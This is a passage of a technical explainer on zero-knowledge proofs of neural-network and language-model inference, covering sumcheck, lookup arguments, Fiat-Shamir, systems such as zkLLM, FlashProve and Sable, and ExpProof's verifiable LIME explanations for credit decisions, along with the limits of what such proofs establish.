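- A × (B × r) = (1 × 64 + 2 × 86, 3 × 64 + 4 × 86) = (236, 536), which leaves (34, 31).
- C × r = (19 × 2 + 22 × 9, 43 × 2 + 50 × 9) = (236, 536), which also leaves (34, 31).

The results agree, as they must if C is correct. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 545, which leaves a remainder of 40 instead of 31. The check misses this error only if the second entry of r is 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. More generally, if a row of C is wrong by d1 in one entry and d2 in the other, the check misses the error only when d1 × r1 + d2 × r2 = 0. That equation holds for 101 of the 10,201 possible vectors, so the chance is again 1 in 101.

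Computing a 2-by-2 product takes 8 multiplications and this check takes 12, so it saves no work here. But for n-by-n matrices, the usual method takes n³ multiplications and the check takes 3n². With n = 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, the usual method takes 134 billion multiplications and the check takes 79 million, about 1,700 times fewer.

The drawback is that the verifier has to read all three matrices, and B might contain the bank's secret weights.

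### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck, a protocol from the early 1990s, reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about one number from each matrix. The verifier first combines the rows of C using a random number s, taking (1 − s) times the first row plus s times the second, then combines the columns the same way using another random number t. With s = 3 and t = 4, combining the rows of the matrix C above gives (91, 106), and combining those two numbers gives 151, which is 50 modulo 101.

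If C is correct, the same number must come from mixing the rows of A and the columns of B first. The rows of A mix to (7, 8) and the columns of B mix to (9, 11), and indeed 7 × 9 + 8 × 11 = 151. The prover now has to convince the verifier that this sum leaves 50 without sending the four numbers. It takes the straight line 7 + k, which gives 7 at k = 0 and 8 at k = 1, and the line 9 + 2k, which gives 9 and 11. It multiplies them and sends the result:

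g(k) = (7 + k) × (9 + 2k) = 63 + 23k + 2k².

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 63 + 88 = 151, which is 50 modulo 101. It then picks a random k, say 5, and finds that g(5) = 228, which is 26 modulo 101. It still has to confirm that lines A and B have the values 12 and 19 at k = 5, since g(5) = 12 × 19.

A prover that had claimed a false C would need a false g to pass the first check. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the false g would match the true one at a randomly chosen k with probability at most 2 in 101. Larger matrices give a sum with more terms, but each round halves the number of terms, so 5,120 terms take only 13 rounds.

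The number 19 is a fixed combination of B's four entries, with coefficients the verifier can compute from k and t. If B contains weights, the prover shows that 19 is consistent with the commitment. In Sable, the prover does this by repeatedly folding the encoded list to half its length using random numbers from the verifier, who spot-checks the folds. If A contains activations, the number 12 becomes a claim about the step that produced them. So the proof works backwards through the network from the reply to the prompt, which the verifier already has.

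The coefficients 63, 23 and 2 reveal something about the weights, so a zero-knowledge version has to mask them. In a common method, the prover first commits to a random polynomial and states its sum. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, and they run sumcheck on g plus the random polynomial times that multiplier. The messages look random, but the final check still works because the prover committed to the random polynomial in advance.

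### Lookup tables for everything else

Transformers need exponentials and square roots, which finite fields don't have. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, gives each earlier token a score. Softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

Provers replace the exponential in softmax with a public table. For example, the table might list 1,024 × e^(−x), rounded, for each whole number x. If the scores are 12, 11 and 9, the prover subtracts each from the largest to get 0, 1 and 3, then looks up 1,024, 377 and 51. These add up to 1,452, so the shares are about 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, almost exactly the true softmax values. A second table handles the division. Normalisation, which rescales each token's row to a standard size, uses a table of inverse square roots. The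 activation function, a fixed curve that the network applies to individual numbers, has its own table.

The prover must show that every pair it used, such as (1, 377), really appears in the table. Sable uses LogUp, a 2022 method by Ulrich Haböck that checks an enormous number of lookups at once. It first combines each pair into one number, using a random multiplier. Call the numbers the prover looked up a_1 to a_N, and let m(v) be how often it claims to have used the table entry v. The verifier then checks, at a random point Z, that

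Σ 1/(Z − a_i) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v),

where the left side adds up all lookups and the right side all table entries. If some a_i is not in the table, the left side has a term that no combination of table entries can reproduce, so the two sides agree at only a small fraction of points.

The one exception is that, modulo 101, a prover could use the same false value 101 times, and the terms would add up to 101/(Z − a), which is 0. Solberg has to guard against this because a proof for 4,096 tokens makes about 108 billion lookups, while the field has only two billion numbers. Sable splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer lookups than the field has numbers.

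The work of proving attention grows faster than the length of the text, because attention computes a score between each token and every earlier token. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds to prove one sequence of the same total length, 16,384 tokens.

### Replacing the verifier's choices with a hash

A provider cannot exchange a long series of messages with every customer who wants to check a reply, and the Fiat-Shamir method, from 1986, makes this exchange unnecessary. Whenever the verifier would pick a random number, the prover hashes the statement and all its own messages so far and uses the result as that number. The verifier later recomputes the same hashes.

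The prover must settle on C before it learns r. If the prover in the Freivalds example had known that r would be (2, 9), it could have added 9 to one entry of C's second row and subtracted 2 from the other. The false row (52, 48) would pass because 52 × 2 + 48 × 9 = 536, the same result as the true row. Using a hash prevents this, since any change to C produces a new r.

A dishonest prover can still try false values of C in private until one passes, which would take about a hundred attempts modulo 101. Real systems therefore draw their random numbers from much larger fields. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2^−103 per attempt, so even 2^60 attempts (about a billion billion) would have at most a 2^−43 chance of success, or about one in nine trillion.

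### From image networks to 400 billion parameters

Early systems proved the forward passes of small image networks. zkCNN, from 2021, adapted sumcheck to convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across a picture. ZKML, from 2024, translated whole models into general-purpose proof circuits and took about an hour to prove a forward pass of a small version of the language model GPT-2.

zkLLM (2024) was a large step up in scale. It combined sumcheck for matrix products with its own lookup method and a special protocol for attention, and proved a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes while hiding the weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, developed faster methods for both the matrix products and the other operations, and also keep the parameters private. They proved GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, though zkLLM takes 15.8 seconds for the same model by their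 own account.

| Date | System | Model (parameters) | Reported proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | zkCNN | convolutional image networks | not comparable | not comparable |
| 2024 | ZKML | GPT-2 (81 million) | 3,652 s | 128 virtual processors |
| 2024 | zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B (13 billion) | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | one A100 GPU |
| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2 (124 million) | 21.8 s | 16-core processor |
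| by Nov 2026 | VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | not given |
| Nov 2026 | FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | one H100 GPU |
| Nov 2026 | Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32.5 billion) | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

Three other projects combine the components differently. DeepProve comes from Lagrange Labs, which dates its first proof of a full language model to August 2025 and offers working examples for GPT-2 and Gemma-3. *NANOZK* splits the model into layers and gives each one a separate proof of constant size. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), the work behind ZK-DeepSeek, uses recursion, in which one proof shows that other proofs are valid. It also needs no trusted setup, a preparatory step in some systems that produces a secret. Anyone who kept that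 secret could forge proofs.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) attributes the VerInf figure to Anthropic. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster per token than VerInf on the same model, although the hardware may have differed. The company Attestable has reported speeds similar to FlashProve's, 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model, but has not published its code. It labels its benchmarks alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

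Model size and text length both affect these times, so Solberg divides by both. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, while FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only the parameters that each token uses. Newer GPUs explain part of this improvement.

### FlashProve

Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from institutions including EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what FlashProve could detect: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the reply.

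The test model was Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick, with 4-bit weights. Its layers use a mixture-of-experts design, in which they contain many alternative subnetworks and each token passes through only a few. A token uses about 16 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. The prover does the arithmetic only for those 16 billion, and loads the weights in segments about the size of a layer. The prover can therefore run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

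FlashProve follows the construction above in outline, using an integer version of the model, tables for the non-linear steps, Reed-Solomon codes and Merkle trees. It uses a 64-bit field, which is larger than Sable's, and its proof hides the weights. Committing to the model takes about 39 minutes. Solberg explains that the commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. With 24 requests in each batch, the provider has to commit again after roughly 16 million requests.

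On one H100 GPU, the prover handles about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds of GPU time. The prover works on 24 requests together, and a batch takes nearly four minutes. Each proof is about 19 megabytes. Anthropic found that proving took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary prompt processing in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

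Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, while the original computation takes about an eighth of a second on a GPU. However, the client can check the proof on an ordinary computer without the weights. A bank's customers may find this delay acceptable, but a certificate that required 1,000 separate proofs would take nearly six hours to check on one thread.

By default, a proof covers only one token and shows that it is the model's top choice after the preceding text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the developers also tried checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. That makes sense because a single forward pass produces the model's predictions at every position. However, checking every token uses a looser test, which doesn't require each token to be the top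 choice.

The developers also proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This matters because a small mistake in a protocol, such as forgetting the limit on lookups, can let a false statement through. FlashProve has two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean and has been proved to accept only statements covered by the soundness result. The fast one is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that people still have to read the Lean statements to confirm that they match the paper and the code. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that the Lean proof of zero knowledge covers single requests but not yet batches.

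FlashProve is a research prototype, and Anthropic has not announced plans to use it for Claude. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with mixture-of-experts models.

### Proving a random sample of the computation

In FlashProve-Next, Song, an independent researcher with no connection to Anthropic's project, tries to avoid both using an integer version of the model and proving every step. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point model and records the intermediate values. After the reply is finished, the provider commits to the record, and a hash selects random pieces of the computation. The provider then proves in zero knowledge that each selected piece is correct to within a stated rounding error.

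FlashProve-Next gives a weaker guarantee because it checks samples of the computation, 105 from each of three pools. With the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong, measured by the work it takes, and still pass. If at least half is wrong, each sample misses the problem with probability at most one half, so 105 samples all miss it with probability at most 2^−105. A provider that tried 2^64 times would get through with a probability of about 2^−41. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

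A threshold of one half is reasonable for catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, since nearly every step would then be wrong. It suits explanations less well because they can depend on very few steps. Whether network B used the applicant's district depended on two internal units, and in a large network the bank could falsify two units with little risk that a sample would include them.

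Even with sampling, proving takes about 100 times as long as running the model, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Song suggests proving a random 1% of replies to keep the total computation manageable.

### What stays hidden

zkLLM, zkGPT and FlashProve all hide the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof hides the activations as well. They do not hide the architecture. The number of layers, their widths and the order of operations determine which equations the prover must satisfy, and the verifier needs to know those equations. A loan applicant would learn the shape of the bank's network but none of the numbers in it. Song aims to hide the architecture too, by fitting different networks into a common public format, but the current version still reveals the rough dimensions.

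The verifier also needs the input and output. A loan applicant knows what she submitted, but language-model providers often add their own instructions before the user's text. In Sable, the client must receive these instructions too, because the proof covers the combined text rather than the user's text alone. FlashProve-Next instead commits to the instructions and keeps them secret.

Even when a proof is zero-knowledge, the machine that produces it can leak information. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights. The current version does not protect against this.

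## What a valid proof of inference does not say

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant and attaches a proof of inference, and the proof passes. The public data are the bank's commitment c, her application x and the decision y. The architecture F, the fixed sequence of operations that turns weights and an input into an output, is public too. The proof shows that the bank knows weights W and a random string z such that

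Commit(W, z) = c and F(W, x) = y.

A valid proof shows that some set of weights opens the commitment, and that running the architecture with those weights on the customer's application gives a refusal. Neither condition involves the bank's explanation, so the bank could send the same proof with "your debts were too high" or with "your income was too low", and it would pass both times.

### Many algorithms, one valid statement

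The two small networks A and B from earlier would both yield valid proofs, although only B's hidden units depend on x2. Both fit the same architecture, in which two hidden units each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero, and the network adds their outputs. B's units compute max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and max(0, x1 − x2), while A's compute max(0, x1) and 0. Both networks output 1 for the input (1, 1), so the two statements being proved differ only in the commitment, which looks random in either case.

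A better proof system would not let the applicant tell which network the bank had used. A proof that revealed this would disclose something about the weights beyond the statement being proved, so it would not be zero-knowledge. Anything she is supposed to learn about the bank's reasons must be written explicitly into the relation being proved.

The relation also doesn't cover how the bank reached its decision. Song notes that FlashProve-Next proves that the prover has a valid record of the computation, whichever machine produced it. The same is true of the two equations above. A loan officer could refuse the applicant out of prejudice, run the network afterwards, find that it refuses her too, and send a valid proof, even though the network played no part in the decision.

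The proof does establish which model produced the output, which is useful to auditors. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, it would let an auditor or user check whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which their results no longer apply. An auditor with access to the bank's weights could study the network in private, conclude that it does not use an applicant's district, and sign the commitment. Each later proof would then show that a decision came from the network the auditor had studied. As Ticong points out, the applicant has to get the commitment from someone she trusts, because the bank could otherwise commit to any network it liked. Showing how the weights were produced requires a separate proof of training.

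The auditor's finding also has to hold on data outside the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many cryptographic certification schemes guarantee a property only on the audit data, so the property may fail on fresh data from the same distribution.

### Committing to the activations

The activations are part of the hidden witness, but seeing them would not tell the applicant much. For the input (1, 1), the hidden units of network B have the values 1 and 0, which do not indicate what either unit represents.

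They can still serve as a basis for further claims. Suppose the bank publishes a second commitment, d, to the activations a, and proves a longer relation:

Commit(W, z) = c, Commit(a, z′) = d, and running F with weights W on x produces the list of activations a and the output y.

Later proofs can refer to d. For network B, the bank could prove that h1 + h2 = 1, or that h1 is greater than h2, without revealing either value. In a language model whose rows contain 5,120 numbers, the claim might be that a public weighted sum of one row exceeds some threshold. Computing that sum takes 5,120 multiplications, whereas a forward pass of Qwen2.5-32B takes over 30 billion for each token. Without the shared commitment, the bank could prove the claim about activations from a different applicant's run.

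Committed activations also reduce the computation needed to prove an intervention. If the bank overwrites a value after layer 48 of a 64-layer network, it only has to rerun and prove the last 16 layers, using the committed values as their other inputs. But someone still has to argue that the overwritten value represents, say, the applicant's debts.

Some systems already commit to a record of the run, but they do so to reduce the computation needed to check inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that puts the record into Merkle trees and opens entries along randomly chosen paths through the computation. For the image network ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, this reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

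Opening an entry of an ordinary Merkle tree reveals its value to the verifier. FlashProve-Next instead opens entries inside a zero-knowledge proof, which hides both the values and their positions in the network. Each entry also includes 256 random bits. Without them, anyone could guess an entry's value and check it by comparing hashes, which would be easy for a single 8-bit activation because it has only 256 possible values.

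Song's design also requires the step that produces a value and every step that uses it to refer to the same entry, so a provider cannot compute with one value and cite another in its explanation. Each entry's hash covers the complete value, whereas an earlier design used a shorter algebraic summary. So many different values fit each summary that a consistent record would almost always exist, whatever the provider had done.

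### The model that is proved and the model that runs

In FlashProve, F is the integer version of the model, and decoding (the choice of each token) is deterministic. Most providers run the floating-point version and often choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Infobae notes that replies produced with floating-point arithmetic or random sampling may differ from what the proof covers.

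FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's top token at each position. Ticong reports that none of the replies matched at every position. The developers scored these replies but did not generate full proofs for them.

Small disagreements add up over a long reply, so this result is less bad than it sounds. If two versions agreed on 99% of tokens, and disagreements were independent, a 500-token reply would match in full less than 1% of the time. Actual agreement can be lower than 99%. The reported figure for Sable is 86.3%, and Song cites about 85% for a system by Lim and Yong that uses fixed-point arithmetic. Ticong describes the mismatch as a compatibility problem and says it does not show that a provider substituted another model.

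Someone has to set the limits for the looser test that FlashProve applies to whole replies. A reply that passes is reasonably likely under the integer model, but passing does not establish how the text was generated, because another model or a person could have written something equally likely.

Because of this mismatch, a certificate may describe a slightly different network from the one that made the decision. Suppose a bank multiplies an applicant's income, in thousands, by 0.37 and approves scores of at least 10. An income of 27.1 gives 10.03, so the bank approves the loan. In the integer version, the weight is rounded to 47/128 and the score is 9.95, which is too low for approval. An explanation of that rejection could be faithful to the integer version even though the bank approved the loan.

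A bank with a small network can make the proved model and the deployed model identical by using the integer version for its actual decisions. This is probably the best solution for loan models. It is harder for a company that serves a large language model, because its hardware and software are built around floating-point arithmetic.

Song raises a second problem with proving a substitute. When the two versions disagree, an honest provider cannot produce an exact proof, and whether they disagree depends on hidden activations. A client who sends many requests and notes which replies lack proofs therefore learns something about the model, even if the proofs themselves are perfectly zero-knowledge.

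### Checking a floating-point run

FlashProve-Next, Song's preprint from November 2026, tries to avoid both problems by proving random samples of the floating-point run itself. To allow for random decoding, the provider commits in advance to a rule for choosing tokens and a secret key that generates the random numbers.

The proof has to tolerate rounding without tolerating much else. For each sampled block (a small piece of the network's computation), it recalculates the outputs from the recorded inputs and the committed weights, then checks for ordinary activations that

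|recorded value − recalculated value| ≤ r.

Choosing r is difficult because honest runs can fail a test that allows an error of, say, 1% of the result. Many systems store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can represent 996 and 1,000 but nothing in between. If a network stores 999 in this format before subtracting it from 1,000, 999 becomes 1,000 and the answer is 0 instead of 1, an error of 100%.

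Song therefore bases r on the size of the terms. A single bfloat16 rounding changes a number by at most one part in 256, so the allowed error in this example would be (1,000 + 999)/256, or about 7.8. That accepts the honest answer of 0, but also any other value from about −6.8 to 8.8. FlashProve-Next requires 32-bit arithmetic for the partial sums in a matrix product, which makes the real bounds much tighter. In tests on five language models, all of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks fell within them.

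Since each block starts from its own recorded inputs, rounding errors do not build up through the network. But a passing check shows only that the block is correct given those inputs, which may be wrong. To certify an activation, a prover would have to prove every step that leads to it from the prompt, which for a late layer is nearly the whole forward pass.

The resulting proof guarantees that the provider has a record of a run that produced this reply. It also guarantees public limits on the share of computation outside the rounding bounds and the share of generated tokens that violate the committed rule. Both shares must be below one half by default. This is different from guaranteeing that F(W, x) = y. The proof is therefore weak evidence about a loan decision that comes down to one word, because that word could be one of the tokens that violate the rule.

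Two valid runs on the same input may also produce different replies, and Song explicitly does not guarantee that they match. This complicates the tests of dependence described earlier. If the bank lowers the applicant's debts and the output changes from "refuse" to "approve", the change might come from rounding. A convincing certificate would have to show that, in each run, the network scored its answer above the other by more than the rounding bounds allow, or both runs would have to use exact arithmetic.

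The system is still a prototype. In its fastest full test, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, proving one reply took 450 seconds of GPU time and produced an 8-megabyte proof. That test drew 153 samples using randomness from an outside source. The faster version of the prover lacks a complete argument that its proofs are zero-knowledge.

### The specification and the program

So far F has been a mathematical function, but the verifier runs a program. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve's developers do not promise that its paper, its protocol written in Lean and its working code all describe the same thing. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions. If the definition of the network left out a scaling step, the theorems would still be correct, but about a different network.

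The developers reduce this risk with an interactive tool that helps people read the Lean statements. The slow Lean verifier also helps. The prover has no such formal backing, so people have to audit it in the usual way.

Mistakes in the prover are less dangerous to the applicant than mistakes in the verifier. Soundness applies to any prover, including one written to cheat, so a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept false statements except with negligible probability. Mistakes in the prover are more dangerous to the bank than to the applicant, because a prover that reuses its random masks, for instance, might reveal the weights.

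FlashProve-Next has a similar gap. Its 696 Lean declarations cover much of the protocol, but no machine-checked proof connects the program that builds the equations to the abstract equations in Lean. Song also has not formally proved the rules for how floating-point errors spread through a block, and relies instead on the tests with honest runs.

Researchers can close part of this gap by starting from the equations that the code actually enforces. One project does this for SP1, Succinct's system for proving that ordinary programs written for RISC-V processors were executed correctly. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, the project proves in Lean that satisfying SP1's real constraints forces the right result for each instruction, as defined by the official formal model of RISC-V. Neural networks rarely have an official model. The nearest thing to a definition is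 often the developer's floating-point code, so someone has to write an exact specification and persuade others that it describes the same network.

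## Proving that an explanation method was run correctly

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked how it had reached this result, the company argued that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further details. The dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this requirement, but it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to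 a supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the score that the company disclosed to the customer showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The Austrian court that referred the case thought the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give incorrect information and customers could not check it.

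An authority with access to the model can check the explanation, but the customer has to trust the authority. With a zero-knowledge proof, she could confirm for herself that the explanation and the refusal came from the same secret model. ExpProof, by Yadav and colleagues, was the first system to offer this. It adds the explanation method LIME to the relation that the bank proves.

### How LIME finds its weights

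For an application x with altered versions z_1 to z_n, LIME gives each version an importance

π_i = exp(−‖x − z_i‖² / σ²),

where ‖x − z_i‖ is the distance between the two applications and σ controls how quickly importance falls with distance. It then looks for the list of feature weights w that minimises

Σ π_i × (f(z_i) − w·z_i)² + ‖w‖₁.

Here w·z_i is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The first term penalises disagreement with the network, and the second penalises large weights, which sets many unimportant ones to exactly zero. Statisticians call this kind of fit a LASSO. The explanation lists the K features with the largest weights.

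Take the earlier applicant with an income of 45 and debts of 30, whose district costs her another 10 points, leaving her with 5 when she needs 10. Suppose LIME tries four versions of her application, raising and lowering her income by 10 and then her debts by 10. The network approves the version with higher income and the one with lower debts, and refuses the other two. If 1 means approval and we leave out the penalty, the formula

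0.5 + 0.05 × (change in income) − 0.05 × (change in debts)

matches all four answers exactly.

None of the four versions changes her district, so the explanation cannot include it. A bank that chose its own samples could therefore keep the district out of every explanation while still running LIME correctly.

### The steps of the proof

To prevent this, ExpProof has the bank and the applicant choose the samples jointly. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights and another to a secret random number. The applicant sends a random number with her application, and the sum of the two numbers becomes the key for generating the samples. For example, if the numbers are added modulo 101, 38 from the bank and 75 from the applicant give a key of 12. Because her number is random, every key is equally likely, whatever number the bank chose. She can't control the samples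 either, because she doesn't know the bank's number.

The bank feeds the key and a counter into Poseidon, a hash function designed to require little computation to prove, and cuts the results into shorter random numbers, which it uses to alter the application. These numbers are evenly spread, so if the method calls for bell-shaped (Gaussian) ones, a lookup table converts them. Another table supplies the exponentials for the importance formula. The proof checks all these steps. It also uses ezkl, an existing library for proofs of inference, to check the committed network's answer on the original application and on every sample. Because a single relation covers the decision and the explanation, the bank cannot use one model for the refusal and another for the reasons.

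Fitting the weights would normally take many rounds of optimisation, and proving each round would take a lot of computation. Yadav and colleagues instead have the bank fit the weights outside the proof, then use the duality gap, a standard idea from optimisation, to prove that the result is close to the best possible.

A case with one sample and one feature is enough to show how it works. Let the feature and the network's output both be 1, and let the penalty be 0.2 times the size of the weight. With the scaling that ExpProof uses, the loss to minimise is

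P(w) = ½(w − 1)² + 0.2|w|.

Now take any number v between −0.2 and 0.2, and define

D(v) = −½v² − v.

D(v) never exceeds P(w), whatever w is. Since (w − 1 − v)² cannot be negative, ½(w − 1)² is at least v(w − 1) − ½v². Also, 0.2|w| is at least −v × w because v is between −0.2 and 0.2. Adding the two inequalities gives P(w) ≥ D(v).

For v = −0.2, D(v) is 0.18, so no weight can have a loss below 0.18. The weight 0.8 has a loss of exactly 0.18, so it is the best. The proof only has to cover this arithmetic, not how the bank found the two numbers. If the bank claimed a weight of 0 to suggest that the feature was irrelevant, the loss would be 0.5, and no permitted v could bring the gap below 0.32.

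In the full version, v contains one number for each sample, and the proof checks that P(w) − D(v) ≤ ε. The tolerance ε is necessary because the proof works with rounded numbers. It must be small because it limits the loss directly but the weights only indirectly. If the samples are spread evenly within 0.2 of the original application in each feature, changing one weight by 0.4 may raise the loss by only about 0.001. A large ε would therefore let the bank choose among noticeably different explanations.

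Finally, the proof sorts the weights and checks that the published ones are the K largest.

### BorderLIME

LIME works poorly for an applicant far from the bank's threshold. If the network refuses every altered version of her application, the samples don't show what would have led to approval. Yadav and colleagues therefore also built BorderLIME, which looks for a nearby application with the opposite result and runs LIME around that application.

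The search moves away from the original application in several random directions, in steps of fixed length, until the decision changes. Suppose the step length is 2 and one direction lowers only the applicant's debts. Her score goes from 5 to 7, 9 and 11, so the network approves her after three steps, at a distance of 6. Another direction raises her income and lowers her debts by equal amounts. Her score then goes from 5 to about 7.8 and 10.7, so the network approves her after two steps, at a distance of 4. BorderLIME keeps the closer point, with an income of about 47.8 and debts of about 27.2, and explains the network's behaviour there.

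The step length should be a distance within which the network's decision does not change for any realistic application. Yadav and colleagues say a bank could compute this distance in advance and prove it once. In their experiments, they instead tried six values and used the smallest one for which the search succeeded on all 50 test applications. If the search fails, the proof uses the original application instead.

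BorderLIME's explanation is probably more useful to someone who wants to know what is keeping her from getting a loan. But it describes how the network behaves around a hypothetical applicant, and other random directions might lead to a different hypothetical applicant.

### The experiments

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets: Adult, which concerns income and has 14 features, and two credit datasets with 23 and 20 features. They trained neural networks with two layers of 16 hidden units, and random forests, which combined the votes of five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 samples and listed five features. The server had 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, but they did not explicitly program ExpProof to divide its work among the processors.

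| Model | Method | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

These times are for the variant that Yadav and colleagues recommend, which uses Gaussian samples and weights them equally. The 1.5-minute maximum given earlier is for the slowest variant of standard LIME on a neural network.

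The models are tiny, with roughly 500 to 700 parameters each, so Qwen2.5-32B is about 50 million times larger. Running one of these small models on 300 samples takes around 200,000 multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second. At FlashProve's speed of about nine seconds per request, 300 forward passes of Llama 4 Maverick would take 45 minutes of GPU time, not including the sampling or the fit. LIME would also need many more samples for a long text, which has far more features than a loan application. For now the method suits a small credit model much better than a language model.

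Dropping the importance formula made little difference to the quality of the explanations because, with the settings used, it gave all the samples nearly the same importance. The samples lay mostly within 0.2 of the original application in each feature, while σ was 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. For evenly spread samples, even the farthest one has an importance of 0.93, compared with 1 for the original.

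To measure fidelity, Yadav and colleagues drew 1,000 fresh points near each test application and counted how often the explanation's linear formula and the model gave the same decision. The variants of LIME scored similarly, and their error bars overlapped heavily. Raising the number of samples from 300 to 5,000 improved fidelity, and at 5,000 samples BorderLIME consistently did better than LIME on neural networks. But using 5,000 samples requires about 17 times as many proved forward passes, and the proving times above are for 300 samples.

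A formula can get a perfect score on this measure without giving any reason for a refusal. If the model refuses everyone similar to an applicant, a formula that gives every feature a weight of zero and always outputs "refuse" agrees with the model every time.

### Correct LIME can still mislead

The fidelity test was part of the experiments but is not part of the proof. A valid proof therefore shows a customer that the bank ran LIME, with the stated settings, on the committed model that made the decision, but not whether LIME describes that model well.

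An explanation method can be run correctly and still produce a misleading explanation. Suppose that, near one application, the network approves if the income and the requested loan both rise or both fall, and refuses if they move in opposite directions. If the method samples each of the four combinations once, the best linear formula gives both features a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 everywhere, even though the two features together determine every decision. The bank can prove that these weights are optimal, but the customer would reasonably conclude from them that neither her income nor the size of the loan mattered.

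Yadav and colleagues assume that somebody chose LIME's settings honestly, but the settings can hide a feature. If LIME lists only the top five of 23 features, it leaves out a district with the sixth-largest weight. ExpProof lets the bank commit to its settings or publish them, which stops it from changing them for particular customers, but the bank could still choose settings that suit it at the start. A regulator could choose the settings for all banks instead.

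Yadav and colleagues present ExpProof as meeting one of three requirements for trustworthy explanations. The other two are that explanations be faithful and stable, and that they withstand deliberate manipulation. ExpProof does not claim to meet either.

### Models trained to give harmless explanations

Yadav and colleagues warn that a developer can train a model to make biased decisions while its explanations look innocuous. The bank can then commit to this model, use it for every customer and run LIME correctly each time. All the proofs pass, because the model was manipulated during training, before the bank committed to its weights.

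The suggested remedy is a proof of training, which shows that the committed weights are the result of running a declared training procedure on committed data. Each training step computes the model's errors on some examples, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to them (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights. The proof has to cover every step. If the declared procedure minimises only prediction errors, the bank cannot have secretly added a second goal, such as making explanations look harmless.

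The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives costs for fine-tuning language models.

| System | What the proof covers | Model (parameters) | Proving time |
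|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | a training run | logistic regression (1,000) | 600 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | one training step | VGG-11 (10.1 million) | 882 s |
| ZkAudit (2024) | one training step | MobileNet v2 (3.5 million) | 328 s |
| zkLoRA (2025) | one fine-tuning step | language models (3 to 13 billion) | 122–249 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | the finished model's loss on 512 tokens | language model (13 billion) | 131 s |

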